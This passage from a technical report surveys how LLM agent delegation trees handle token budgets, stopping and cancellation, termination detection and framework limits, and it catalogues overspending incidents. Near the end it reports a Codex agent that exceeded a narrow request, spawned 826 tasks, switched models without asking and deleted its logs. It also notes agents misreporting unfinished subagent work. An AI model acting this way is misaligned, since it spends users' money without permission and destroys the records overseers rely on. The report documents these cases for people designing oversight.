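| Cap enforced, with an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Telling the agent its cap reduced average token use by 8%, but the average was still six times the cap. Most of the tokens came from 121 runs that continued until a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens stopped them. The agent thus ignored the cap mainly on tasks it was failing to solve, which are also the tasks where a budget matters most. It had few ways to save tokens, because the harness asked for a complete program at every turn.

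Stating the enforced cap helped no more than the unrelated sentence used as a control. Compared with agents given no extra text, agents told the cap solved 4.4 percentage points more tasks, and agents told only that their task was one of a batch solved 7.2 points more. A running countdown of tokens did no better than a neutral message repeated at every turn.

This result weakens the evidence for the budget messages that Liu and colleagues tested, because their main comparison was with agents that received no extra text. Both findings can still be right, because a search agent can easily count its remaining searches but no agent can reliably count its own tokens. Nabi and colleagues suggest that budgets counted in actions may work better. They also mainly tested a fairly small open model on short tasks, and stronger models may make better use of a stated budget.

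Forecasts can be more useful when the harness acts on them. Lin and colleagues tested how well models predict their remaining needs, and also calculated the effect of having the harness stop a run as soon as the model judged the task impossible. Depending on the model, this would cut token use in failed runs by 28% to 64% and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It would save almost no tokens on short search tasks, which usually ended before the model recognised a failure.

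### From one agent to a whole tree

These budget tests all used single agents, so they do not measure the difficulties that a delegation tree adds. A parent has to forecast how much its subagents will spend before seeing any of their work. It also has to divide its budget among their prompts, because copying the full amount into each prompt multiplies the total, just as copying a task count does.

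*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) has 304 tasks in which every action has a price, and it includes a test that varies the budget to see whether the agent chooses different tools. Researchers could adapt this design to test delegation trees by putting a price on each subagent, varying the budget and recording how many subagents the root agent starts.

A budget stated in the prompt may help an agent plan its searches, but it cannot replace an enforced limit. In *Agent in a Bottle*, 21 of the 60 single-agent runs used up their stated budget before the harness stopped them. In a tree, more agents can exceed their share.

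In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, enforcing the cap without mentioning it lowered the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points, and changes of wording recovered far less than that. The size of the cap mattered more than the wording. On a smaller set of tasks, agents solved 63.0% with a cap that allowed about one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. If an enforced budget hurts results, raising it will therefore probably help more than rewording the prompt.

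## How agents stop, and how completion and cancellation pass between them

An enforced budget makes an agent stop, whether or not it has done its job. An agent terminates when it stops running for any reason, whether it judges that it is done, reaches a limit, crashes or is cancelled. It succeeds when it meets its goal. A search for ten sources that ends at the sixth because the money ran out has terminated without succeeding.

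In a delegation tree, a subagent can succeed at its own task while its parent's stopping condition remains unmet. Suppose a root agent has four subagents researching when a bridge opened, and it must stop when two sources agree. The newspaper subagent reports 1923 and the council minutes subagent reports 1932. Both have completed their tasks, but the root still needs more work from its subagents. If both had reported 1923, the root would have its answer and would need to stop the two subagents that were still searching.

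### How a result travels up

If a harness returns only a subagent's text, the parent has to guess from the wording whether the subagent finished. In earlier versions of Claude Code, for example, when a usage limit or server error ended a subagent's run, the parent could receive the error text as if it were the subagent's findings. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.199, Claude Code reports the failure to the parent.

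Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, labels each result with how the subagent ended. The labels below come from Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*.

| What happened to the subagent | What Hermes records |
|---|---|
| It gave a final answer | "completed" |
| Its answer did not fit the required format, even after one correction | "completed", with the raw text and a list of format errors |
| It used up its turns | The turn limit as the reason for ending, and a mark that the work is truncated |
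| It stopped making progress | "timeout" or "stalled", and how long it had been inactive |
| A user or its parent stopped it | "interrupted", with the last text it produced |
| The program running it disappeared | "unknown" |

A "completed" status therefore does not guarantee a usable answer. Hermes keeps the raw text of a badly formatted answer because the parent can often extract what it needs from it without repeating a task that may have taken an hour. But a parent that checks only the status could accept an answer with no opening date.

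A result reaches the parent and takes effect in three steps:

1. **The subagent writes its final message.** This message can be wrong even about the subagent's own work. A Hermes subagent might start a program that watches for test results and report that it is running, but Hermes shuts down a subagent's remaining programs when the subagent finishes. The harness therefore adds the names of any programs it shut down to the result.
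2. **The harness delivers the message.** If the parent is waiting, it receives the result directly. If the subagent runs in the background, which is now the default in Claude Code, the parent receives a notice in a later turn. Before version 2.1.211, Claude sometimes reported results for a background subagent that had not finished.
3. **The parent decides what to do.** It can accept the result, ask the same subagent for more, or start another. Claude Code can resume most finished subagents with their full history, so "done" does not have to be permanent.

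A developer can also misread a log and think a subagent has finished. OpenAI warns users of its Agents API that a subagent may still be working even when the log shows the action of creating or waiting for it as completed.

The timing of delivery affects when a parent can apply a stopping condition. Like Codex, Hermes by default returns a batch's results together, once every subagent has finished. If four subagents are looking for the bridge's opening date, the root receives no answers until the slowest has finished, even if the first two agree. Hermes can deliver each result separately, but Nous Research leaves this off because each delivery starts a new turn for the parent, and a call with 15 tasks could interrupt it 15 times.

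In deeper trees, every parent on the way up repeats these steps. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes results moving up one level at a time. Each parent receives reports only from its direct subagents and combines them before sending its own. If a subagent two levels down finds nothing, the root may never get that information unless the agent between them includes it in its report.

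### How a stop travels down

A user who stops an agent usually wants its subagents to stop as well. In Hermes, the /stop command ends the session's background subagents and the descendants they are waiting for. The harness interrupts the lower agents first, so their parent's interrupted result can include their partial results. If the user stops the bridge search after six sources, what the subagents have written about those six can still reach the root.

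A parent agent can also stop one of its subagents, but the stop takes effect only at the end of the subagent's current step. If the parent sends a correction instead, the subagent may finish before receiving it. Hermes then returns the undelivered correction with the result, so the parent can tell that the subagent finished under its old instructions.

In OpenClaw, the effect depends on which command the user or program sends. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* distinguishes these cases:

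| Event | Effect on subagents |
|---|---|
| A stop aimed at one parent run | Cancels that run's subagents and their descendants |
| /stop in the chat | Cancels the chat's active tree and clears its queued work |
| The program command chat.abort without a run number | Leaves subagents running |
| The parent finishes, pauses or times out | Leaves subagents running |

A subagent that is still running after its parent has ended is an orphan. Orphans can be deliberate, for example when a parent starts a long job and has nothing else to do. But in OpenClaw, subagents can keep spending money after their parent times out, and a user who sets a time limit on the parent might expect it to cover the whole tree.

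Restarting the software does not reliably stop subagents either. OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted subagents from their transcripts, but stops resuming any that repeatedly need recovery within a short time. Hermes does not resume subagents that were running. It records their outcome as "unknown" because it cannot determine which outside effects, such as sending an email, had already happened.

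Cancellation can also fail for some agents and succeed for others. OpenClaw treats this as an error and reports how many subagents stopped and how many did not. If a user resets a conversation and some of its subagents fail to stop, OpenClaw reports the failure before clearing the conversation, so the user can still find the remaining tasks and try again.

In Claude Code, whether Claude can restart a stopped subagent also depends on who stopped it. If Claude stopped it, a later message from Claude starts it again. If the user stopped it, Claude Code refuses the message, and only the user can restart the subagent. Without this rule, Claude could undo the user's decision by sending the subagent another message.

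Some Codex apps have a panel for stopping all running subagents, and users can also ask Codex to stop a particular one. According to OpenAI, Codex by default records a message when someone interrupts an agent, so the model has a record of the interruption. The Codex documentation does not specify what happens to subagents when only their parent stops, so users may need to check for any still running.

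### How often agents stop at the wrong time

The most detailed evidence on stopping errors comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), which collected 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent systems. The researchers drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 transcripts, which six experts helped to analyse. The experts' agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then helped to label the larger collection.

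Three of the 14 failures concern stopping or repeating work:

| Failure | What happens | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats steps it has already completed | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents continue because they do not recognise that they should stop | 12.4% |
| Premature termination | Work ends before the agents have shared what they need or met the goal | 6.2% |

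These are shares of failures, not of runs, and a run can contain several failures, so the 12.4% does not mean that one run in eight continued too long. The researchers recorded missed stopping conditions twice as often as premature endings. The systems used models that are now old, and several were teams with fixed roles instead of trees that grow by delegation, so the shares may differ in current delegation trees.

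*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to newer models and reports that step repetition was the most common failure for every model tested. With Gemini 3 Flash, however, repetition appeared in more of the successful runs (71%) than the failed ones (59%), so a harness that stopped every agent that repeated itself would have ended many runs that were going to succeed. The paper's overall percentages match those of Cemri and colleagues to the decimal point, so they do not count as an independent replication.

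Other studies from 2026 found the same types of error but did not measure their frequency in a comparable way. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorted problems that developers reported in open-source projects, and 22.0% concerned how the software coordinates and runs agents. This group includes failures to stop and premature endings. An AutoGen user reported that ending the receiving agent did not end the program, while a Flowise user reported that a chain of agents stopped after the first one. These reports suggest that stopping errors can come from the harness as well as from a model's judgement.

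*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traced failures to incorrect reasoning and to agents that agreed too early, ignored corrections or did not recover from errors. The researchers note that their design does not capture every problem in runs that ended correctly, so successful teams may also agree too early without the study recording it.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each hold private information. One type of failure it describes is submitting a result while a request to another agent is still unanswered. A parent makes much the same mistake if it answers the user before a background subagent has reported.

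### Two agents that wait for each other

Agents can also fail to stop even when each follows a sensible rule. Suppose a writer agent must answer every question and declare its draft final once a reviewer agent approves it. The reviewer may approve only final drafts and must ask when unsure. It asks, "Is this draft final?" The writer answers, "It will be once you approve it." The reviewer cannot approve a draft that is not final, so it asks again.

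Each reply is correct but leaves both agents where they started, so the exchange can continue until something outside the two rules ends it. One reported loop of clarification requests between agents cost $47,000. A turn limit may not help if it applies separately to each invocation and every reply starts a new one.

If the agents' rules tell them to wait instead of asking, the same conflict causes a deadlock. The writer waits for approval, the reviewer waits for a final draft, and neither sends anything. A deadlock uses fewer tokens than an endless conversation, but it also leaves the work unfinished.

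Silence alone does not show whether a group of agents is finished or stuck. Misra and Chandy studied this problem in *Termination Detection of Diffusing Computations in Communicating Sequential Processes* (1982), for ordinary programs that can exchange a message only when the sender and receiver are both ready. They call a program blocked if it has finished, or if none of the programs it is waiting for is ready to communicate with it. All activity has ceased when every program is blocked, whether the programs have completed their work or are stuck waiting for each other.

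Giving one agent the power to decide can prevent both the endless conversation and the deadlock. Cemri and colleagues tried something similar in ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. Giving the chief executive agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. For the writer and reviewer, a developer could let the reviewer approve a draft that hasn't been declared final, or have the harness return the dispute to their parent after three exchanges.

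### How the root can learn that all work has ceased

A root agent cannot reliably tell whether all work has stopped by asking each agent in turn whether it is idle. Agent A might report that it is idle. Agent B, which is still working, might then send A a new task, become idle and report that to the root. Both reports were true when they were made, but A is working again.

This can happen in current systems. Claude Code subagents with the messaging tool can message other named agents, and a message to a completed subagent can restart it.

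In 1980, the computer scientists Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published an algorithm that detects when what they called a diffusing computation has finished. Only the root is active at first, and work spreads through messages. An active agent can send messages and can become idle at any time, but an idle agent becomes active only when it receives a message.

Each agent keeps a count of the messages it has sent that the recipients have not yet acknowledged. It also remembers its engager, the agent whose message brought it into the computation. Shankar (2018), in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations*, gives these rules:

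1. When an agent sends a work message, it adds 1 to its count.
2. When an agent receives a work message, it becomes active. If it has no engager, it records the sender as its engager and delays the acknowledgement. If it already has one, it acknowledges the message immediately.
3. When an agent receives an acknowledgement, it subtracts 1 from its count.
4. When an agent other than the root is idle and its count is 0, it acknowledges its engager's message and forgets its engager. When the root is idle and its count is 0, it reports that all work has ceased.

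Here is an example with a root R and three other agents, A, B and C. The last four columns give each agent's count after the event.

| Event | R | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R sends work to A and B, and becomes the engager of both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A sends work to C, and becomes C's engager | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B also sends work to C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C already has an engager, so it acknowledges B's message immediately | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
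| R and A finish their own work and become idle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B becomes idle and acknowledges R's message | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C finishes all its work, becomes idle and acknowledges A's message | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A is idle and its count is 0, so it acknowledges R's message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R is idle and its count is 0, so it reports that all work has ceased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C acknowledges B's message before doing the work B requested. This is safe because A is still waiting for C, and R is still waiting for A. An acknowledgement means only that the sender no longer has to keep track of the message, not that the recipient has completed the task.

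The root never reports completion too early, because every active agent belongs to a tree that begins at the root and links each agent to the one that engaged it. An agent's count is the number of agents it currently engages, plus the work messages it has sent and the acknowledgements sent to it that are still in transit. If the root's count is 0, it engages no other agent, so it is alone in the tree. Every agent outside the tree is idle and has a count of 0, so none of its work messages is in transit. If the root is also idle, all work has stopped.

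The root also eventually reports. Once all work has stopped, the agents at the bottom of the tree receive their last acknowledgements, their counts reach 0 and they leave the tree. The agents above them can then do the same, until only the root remains. Every work message needs one acknowledgement, so the method doubles the number of messages, though a harness can send the acknowledgements without calling a model.

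An ordinary delegation tree needs less bookkeeping if agents communicate only with their parents and subagents, and every parent waits for all its subagents. A subagent's final message can then serve as the acknowledgement of its prompt. Hermes subagents wait in this way for any workers they start. This fails if a parent can send its final message while its subagents are still running, because the root's count could then reach 0 while orphans continue.

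The proof also assumes that every message arrives. If an acknowledgement disappears or an agent crashes before sending one, the root may wait forever.

Even with perfect delivery, the algorithm detects only that activity has stopped. If the writer and reviewer are waiting for each other, the root correctly reports that all work has stopped, although nobody has approved the draft. If they keep exchanging messages, the root correctly makes no report, and the exchange ends only when a user or parent cancels it or the harness enforces a limit.

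## Limits on depth, number and steps in current frameworks

A harness can limit a delegation tree's depth, the number of subagents that run at once or start in total, the steps each agent takes, or the money spent. Current tools use different combinations of these limits. Claude Code and OpenAI's Multi-agent both cap the number of subagents running at once but not the total.

Multi-agent is a beta feature of OpenAI's Responses API, which lets developers' programs call the company's models. When a developer turns on multi-agent for a request, the model handling it can start a tree of subagents that share its tools.

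### The defaults

These are the default settings in autumn 2026, except for Codex, whose figures date from May.

| Tool | What the limit counts | Default | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Depth | 3 | Tree-wide |
| Claude Code | Subagents running at once | 20 | Tree-wide |
| Claude Code | Subagents in total | No limit | – |
| Claude Code | Turns | No limit unless the subagent's definition sets one | Per-agent |
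| Claude Agent SDK | Money | No limit unless the developer sets one | Tree-wide |
| OpenAI Multi-agent | Depth | No fixed limit | – |
| OpenAI Multi-agent | Subagents active at once | 3, not counting the root | Tree-wide |
| OpenAI Multi-agent | Subagents in total | No fixed limit | – |
| Codex | Depth | 1 | Tree-wide |
| Codex | Agent threads open at once | 6 | Tree-wide |
| OpenClaw | Depth | 5 | Tree-wide |
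| OpenClaw | Active children | 5 | Per-agent |
| OpenClaw | Children running at once | 8 | Per-agent |

The three depth limits are comparable because each counts the layers of subagents below the root. OpenAI's default for Codex is 1, so the root can start subagents but they cannot start their own.

Users can raise some of these limits much further than others. OpenClaw accepts a depth of 1 to 5, with 5 as the default, and 1 to 20 active children per agent. Anthropic lets users replace its limit of 20 with any positive whole number. OpenAI recommends three active subagents for most work with Multi-agent but sets no upper bound.

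Codex also has a setting for whether the model may delegate without being asked. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, describes a mode in which Codex starts subagents only if the user asks for them in the prompt. Instructions in the project's files cannot override this. In the "proactive" mode, Codex can delegate whenever it predicts that doing so will help, but the caps on depth and open threads still apply.

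Spending limits often apply to a customer instead of a delegation tree. Claude Code subagents draw on the same subscription allowance as the main conversation. An organisation can also route its developers' requests through a gateway, a server with its own spending limits. In October 2026, Anthropic added monthly budgets shared by a group, on top of each member's own limit. A shared budget eventually stops a runaway tree, but that tree may already have spent the group's money for the month.

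### Eight weeks of changes to Claude Code

Claude Code's defaults changed several times in the summer of 2026. Until June, only the main conversation could start subagents. The changelog kept by Anthropic (2026) and the company's release notes give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Maximum depth | Running at once | Total per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 10 | 5 | No limit | No limit |
| July 17 | 5 | No limit | 200 |
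| July 21 | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| July 24 | 3 | 20 | 200 |
| August 7 | 3 | 20 | No limit |

Anthropic introduced the five-level limit "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". At first the limit applied only to subagents running in the background, and those that a parent waited for could form chains of any length until Anthropic fixed the fault. According to *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex's earlier design also let subagents start further generations indefinitely.

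The cap of 200 subagents was the only one of these limits that bounded the size of a whole tree. Anthropic added it to stop runaway delegation loops and removed it three weeks later so that long-running sessions could keep starting new agents. The counter covered a whole session, which can include many separate requests, so someone who made 50 requests, each needing four subagents, would reach the cap without any loop. Clearing the conversation reset the counter but also cleared the context the user was working with.

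A limit on each request would better distinguish a long day's work from a runaway tree of agents. Claude Code's scripted workflows already have such a limit, the cap of 1,000 agents per run. Since July 24 they have also had a default size guideline of fewer than 15 agents. The guideline is only advice to the model, and the enforced cap is more than 60 times higher, so a workflow can far exceed the guideline before the harness stops it.

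The July 17 release also limited web searches to 200 per session by default. A large research tree may reach this limit before it reaches the limits on subagents. If all subagents' searches count towards it, as a session-wide limit implies, 64 agents would have about three searches each.

### What happens when an agent reaches a limit

A harness can remove the tool for starting subagents, reject a particular call, or stop an agent and return its work so far.

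Claude Code and OpenClaw remove the delegation tool at the maximum depth, so an agent in the bottom layer doesn't use turns on attempts that would fail. In Claude Code, that agent does the delegated work itself and returns one summary. OpenClaw applies the current depth setting to existing subagents too, so they gain or lose the tool when a user changes the limit.

A fork in Claude Code is an exception. It keeps the tool at the maximum depth, but using the tool returns an error. The likely reason is cost, since a fork has exactly the same tool list as its parent, which lets the provider reuse the stored version of their shared text. Removing a tool would change that text.

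Codex blocks attempts to exceed the maximum depth. If Claude tries to start another subagent when 20 are already running, Claude Code returns an error with an instruction not to retry. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), Claude then does the work directly or asks the user to raise the setting.

This refusal can affect how many tasks get done. Suppose a parent tries to start one subagent for each of 25 documents, and the last five are refused. The parent could start those five once some of the others have finished, but a model that has just read an instruction not to retry may check the five documents itself. If it does neither, the user gets 20 checked documents instead of 25, even though every subagent that started has succeeded.

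Nous Research's Hermes is stricter about oversized batches. By default it accepts at most ten tasks in a batch, and if a parent submits twelve, the tool returns an error instead of silently dropping the last two. The parent has to revise the batch, but it cannot mistake ten results for all twelve.

Turn limits stop a subagent that is already working. In Claude Code, a subagent that reaches its limit returns its output marked as partial, and the parent can resume it. Versions before 2.1.246 did not mark the output, so the parent had to judge from the wording whether the work was finished.

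### Whether a subagent starts with a fresh step counter

In Claude Code, the turn limit applies to each subagent separately, and the harness creates a new subagent for every call. Even a root agent on its last turn can therefore start a subagent with a full allowance of turns.

Resuming a subagent also appears to extend its turn limit. Anthropic describes this as a new run under the same identifier and offers it as a way to continue after the limit is reached, so the resumed subagent must get more turns. If each run gets a full 20 turns, a subagent that is resumed four times can take 100 in total. The limit then caps the subagent's total work only if the parent decides not to resume it.

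A misspelled field name can remove the turn limit. Claude Code ignores field names it does not recognise and reports no error in the session, so a subagent defined with `maxturns: 20` instead of `maxTurns: 20` runs with no turn limit. Since version 2.1.296, users can find such mistakes in the debug log.

The list of subagent types an agent may start has a similar problem. When an agent runs as the main conversation, its definition can restrict it to certain types, such as workers and researchers. When the same agent runs as a subagent, Claude Code ignores the list and lets it start any type that the depth limit allows. To prevent a subagent from delegating at all, its author has to leave the tool for starting subagents out of the definition or explicitly deny it.

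Time limits can also apply to each subagent separately. In Vaughan's example configuration for Codex's spreadsheet jobs, each worker may run for 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. If a spreadsheet has 1,000 rows and six workers run at a time, the job needs 167 rounds and could take 83.5 hours without any worker exceeding its limit.

Step limits are also a poor substitute for a budget, because one step can cost far more than another.

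### How five children per agent can become 3,905 subagents

OpenClaw's defaults allow five active children per agent and five layers of subagents. If every agent above the bottom layer uses its full allowance, the number of subagents active at the same time is

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905.

This total excludes the root. The bottom layer holds 3,125 subagents, or 80% of the total. The 780 in the layers above would mostly be waiting for reports, so the number making model calls at any moment would be closer to 3,125. At 10 cents per subagent, the tree would cost about $390.

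OpenClaw also limits each parent to eight children running at once. This does not reduce the total, because each parent can have only five active children by default. The limit has an effect only if a user raises the number of active children above eight. At the maximum of 20, the same calculation gives 3,368,420 active subagents, but each parent could have no more than eight of its 20 children running at once.

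The number of subagents that can run at once depends on whether that second limit applies to the whole tree or to each parent. In its September 2026 documentation, OpenClaw described the limit of eight as a global cap, which would have held the whole tree to eight running subagents. By October, it described the limit as applying to each parent separately, so that a nested parent's children do not share the root's slots. The setting was still eight, but under the new description the ceiling for the whole tree rose from eight to thousands.

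Few users would see a tree this large, because models rarely use their full allowance at every level and the provider's request limits would probably slow the tree first. But the calculation shows that a small per-agent limit gives little protection in a deep tree. Lowering the maximum depth to 2 cuts the total to 30 subagents.

A shared limit prevents this growth, but it can leave too few slots for the lower layers. In a tree with a fan-out of 4 and a depth of 3, the first two layers contain 4 + 16 = 20 subagents, which equals Claude Code's limit. If parents waiting for reports count as running, those two layers fill every slot and none of the 64 subagents in the bottom layer can start.

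Claude Code refuses new subagents in this situation, so the 16 parents in the second layer can do the searches themselves. A harness that queued the new subagents could deadlock, because every parent would be waiting for a child, and no child could start until a parent finished and freed its slot. To avoid this, a harness with a queue has to leave waiting parents out of the count.

### How three at a time can become any number

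OpenAI's Multi-agent allows three active subagents across the tree by default. When one finishes, another can start, so the limit never permanently stops the tree from adding subagents.

If each subagent takes at least t minutes and at most c can run at once, the number that can finish in T minutes is at most

c × T / t.

If three subagents run at a time and each takes two minutes, the tree can run 90 in an hour and 720 in an eight-hour night, which would cost $72 at 10 cents each. Claude Code's 20 slots would allow 4,800 over the same night. An overnight run of 360 subagents, like the one reported on OpenAI's forum, is therefore possible with only a few running at a time.

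If a tree runs three subagents at a time, at most 15 will have finished after ten minutes, so a user who checks then can stop it before it costs much. The limit protects users less when they start a job before going to bed. A time limit on the whole run would bound the total, because it would fix T in the formula.

Multi-agent also has no fixed depth limit. A subagent could start one successor and finish without waiting for it, and the successor could do the same. Only one or two subagents would be active at any moment, but the tree would grow one layer deeper with each successor. Claude Code's depth limit would end such a chain after three subagents. It would not stop a root that kept starting new subagents directly, since those are all in the first layer.

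Some subagents also escape Claude Code's limit on the number running at once:

- Resuming a finished subagent takes a slot without checking whether one is free, so a parent that resumes several can push the number above 20.
- A fork that the user starts by command takes a slot, but the limit never blocks it.
- Scripted workflows and teams of agents have limits of their own.
- Sessions that use an effort setting called ultracode are exempt.

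Some of these exceptions are reasonable. For example, a user who starts a fork by hand has made a deliberate choice. But Claude Code enforces the limit of 20 only when Claude starts a new subagent in an ordinary session, so users can't rely on it as a strict maximum if, for instance, their computer cannot handle more.

### What a low depth limit costs

With only one layer of subagents, the root has to divide the whole job itself. According to JessYT's *Claude Code Subagents Can Now Spawn Their Own Subagents*, Claude Code's main session had to do any finer division of the work before June 2026.

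A one-layer limit on delegation mainly affects the root's context, which has to hold every subagent's report. Suppose a user wants to search four archives for the bridge's opening date, each archive has 16 boxes, and every box needs its own subagent. With two layers, the root starts four subagents, each of which starts 16 more. If every report is 1,000 tokens, the root reads 4,000 tokens. With one layer, the root has to start all 64 box subagents itself and read 64,000 tokens. The two-layer tree uses only four more subagents.

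Anthropic's example of nesting is a reviewer that starts a separate subagent to verify each problem it finds. Under Codex's default depth of 1, the reviewer would have to return its list of problems to the root, which would then start the verifiers. The same checks are possible, but they need an extra handoff, and the root has to pass on details that only the reviewer has seen.

A low limit can also make answers worse, as it did for GPT-5 on the task about pairs of entries. Gandhi and colleagues trained a recursive agent that used an average of four levels on the web research tasks that only it could solve, one more than Claude Code allows by default. A model without that training might gain less from the fourth level. For some models, a low limit does no harm. Qwen3-Coder, for example, did best on the code questions when it could not delegate at all.

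Depth is also an imprecise measure of what a tree will cost. A chain of six subagents, each starting the next, exceeds the default depth limits in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. Claude Code and OpenClaw do allow a two-layer tree with a fan-out of 4, which has 20 subagents. A developer who wants to control cost without ruling out narrow, deep trees could permit more depth and cap the total number of subagents per request.

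## Recorded cases of runaway delegation and overspending

Recorded overspending comes more often from agents repeating themselves than from delegation trees growing too large. *Token Budgets* includes a catalogue of incidents compiled by Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, in which 27 of the 110 entries concern retry loops and 11 concern delegation. One of the largest reported losses came from delegation, in a Codex run with 826 child tasks, but the evidence for that case is thin.

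### How Khan built the catalogue

The entries come from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults in it. Khan built the catalogue in four steps:

1. Khan selected popular projects for building or running agents. Each had at least 1,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, and either offered a budget or token limit or had a fault report with overspending in its title. This left 21 projects.
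2. Khan searched their fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".
3. From 167 candidates, Khan kept the 110 that gave a dollar loss or a rise in token use, described how the failure happened, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem.
4. Khan labelled each entry, and a second person labelled them again without seeing the first set of labels.

Only 63 of the 110 entries are confirmed incidents, in which a user reported overspending. Another 28 are gaps that a framework's maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for a budget feature, and 5 are borderline.

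The two raters agreed well (0.837 out of a possible 1) on whether each entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. This agreement does not directly support the count of 63 confirmed incidents, because Khan grouped those separately and they do not correspond to any of the four labels. The two bug labels together cover 82 entries.

The raters agreed much less, at 0.44, on the mechanism behind each entry. Khan therefore treats these eight groups as exploratory:

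| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | An agent or its software keeps repeating a failed step | 27 |
| Poor cost visibility | The software reports costs wrongly or not at all | 22 |
| Growing context | Calls carry more and more text | 13 |
| Storage | Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 |
| No overall budget | The framework has no spending cap, or its cap stops working unnoticed | 12 |
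| Delegation fan-out | Subagents together spend more than the budget allows | 11 |
| Dropped settings | The software discards settings meant for the model provider | 6 |
| Images and other media | An attachment uses far more tokens than expected | 6 |

The table covers all 110 entries, so the 11 on delegation may include gaps and feature requests as well as confirmed incidents. *Token Budgets* at one point calls the delegation fault the most common failure in the catalogue, but it ranks sixth of eight in the paper's own count.

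### Why the catalogue cannot show how often agents overspend

The catalogue is good evidence that overspending recurs across independently developed projects. It does not show how common overspending is, because Khan chose projects partly for their overspending reports and did not count runs that stayed within budget. The catalogue also leaves out closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent.

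To check whether the search terms had created the pattern, Khan took a second sample of 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems. Khan collected 3,461 fault reports, read 186 of them and found 63 possible cases, coincidentally the same number as the confirmed incidents. The possible cases came from 12 of the 20 projects (60%), but this percentage does not measure how often runs overspent. Only one person coded this sample.

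The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, with 15 more in the first four months of 2026. The number of agent frameworks and reports also grew over this period, so Khan does not conclude that overspending became more common.

Khan also found no case where anything prevented an overrun before it cost at least one user money. Fault reports are unlikely to include such cases, because a user whose agent stops at its limit has little reason to file one.

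### What the entries describe

In the typical delegation entry, the software checks the budget, but several subagents run the check at the same moment. Suppose $2 remains and four subagents are each about to make a $1 call. All four checks show $2 available, so all four calls go ahead and the tree goes $2 over budget. Khan reproduced this fault and wrote a budget library that prevents it.

An entry about Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, describes the opposite problem. An example in the framework's documentation used several agents with a token limit, and it failed because it hit the limit before the agents finished the job. In another entry, a maintainer of OpenAI's kit for building agents discussed how to end a run gracefully when an agent runs out of turns, and wrote, "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

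When a conversation outgrows the context window, Claude Code compacts it by replacing earlier text with a summary. In the two Claude Code entries, it kept compacting in a loop. One user spent $235 in four days this way, and a fix followed two days after the report.

Limits can also miss expensive steps. In Mastra, another agent framework, a component that limits tokens did not run on every pass through the agent's loop. A separate Mastra entry describes a model that observed the agent's work and used up to 2 million tokens in a single request, which a cap on the number of calls would have counted as one call.

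A user of the document-search tool Danswer reported the largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150, which makes up much of the catalogue's dollar total. The evidence for losses of tens of thousands of dollars comes from individual accounts of varying quality.

### The Codex request that became 826 tasks

On July 10, 2026, a Codex user asked an agent to check the user interface in one part of a product. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent started 826 child tasks and used tokens worth an estimated $78,000, or about $94 per task. The work spread from the interface to the server software, the login system, audits, certification and release.

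The user had chosen GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting, but the agent switched to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra without asking. In *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, Willison describes Ultra as a mode that uses subagents aggressively. The switch may therefore have increased both the number of tasks and the price of each.

The user had no spending cap and no alerts. Cross also blames the lack of a limit on depth or steps, but a depth limit might not have helped. If the root agent started all 826 tasks itself, the tree had only one layer, which Codex's default depth limit of 1 would have allowed. The default limit of six open threads would have slowed the run without ending it. A cap on the total number of tasks would have worked better, since 100 tasks at the same average cost would have come to about $9,400.

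Delegation multiplied the spending, but the agent had also gone far beyond the request. A single agent could also have moved on from the interface to the login system, though it would probably have spent the money more slowly. The security company Forcepoint, which Cross cites, calls this kind of cascade "denial-of-wallet", where one ordinary-looking request leads to hundreds of operations, each too small to trigger a rate limit.

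The case became public only on September 26, and the $78,000 is an estimate. Cross reports that the agent deleted most of its logs. The user recovered records of about 2,550 conversation threads, but these contain only metadata, which does not show why the agent started each task. Cross suspects a fault in the test version of Codex that the user was running. That is plausible, but other causes, such as an instruction in the project's files, are hard to rule out without the logs.

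### A Codex session that started 76 times

Later that month, another Codex user used up an entire usage allowance without getting an image. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, the user describes about 25,660 model calls over some 20 hours. One session ran for 15.7 hours and made 2,056 calls.

This user often works with subagents and ran larger jobs earlier in July that finished normally. The user blames a loop in the Codex app, not delegation. One session started 76 times in 29.3 hours, and several compacted their context 13 or 14 times within a minute. Large batches of sessions came from an automation feature, not from the user or a parent agent.

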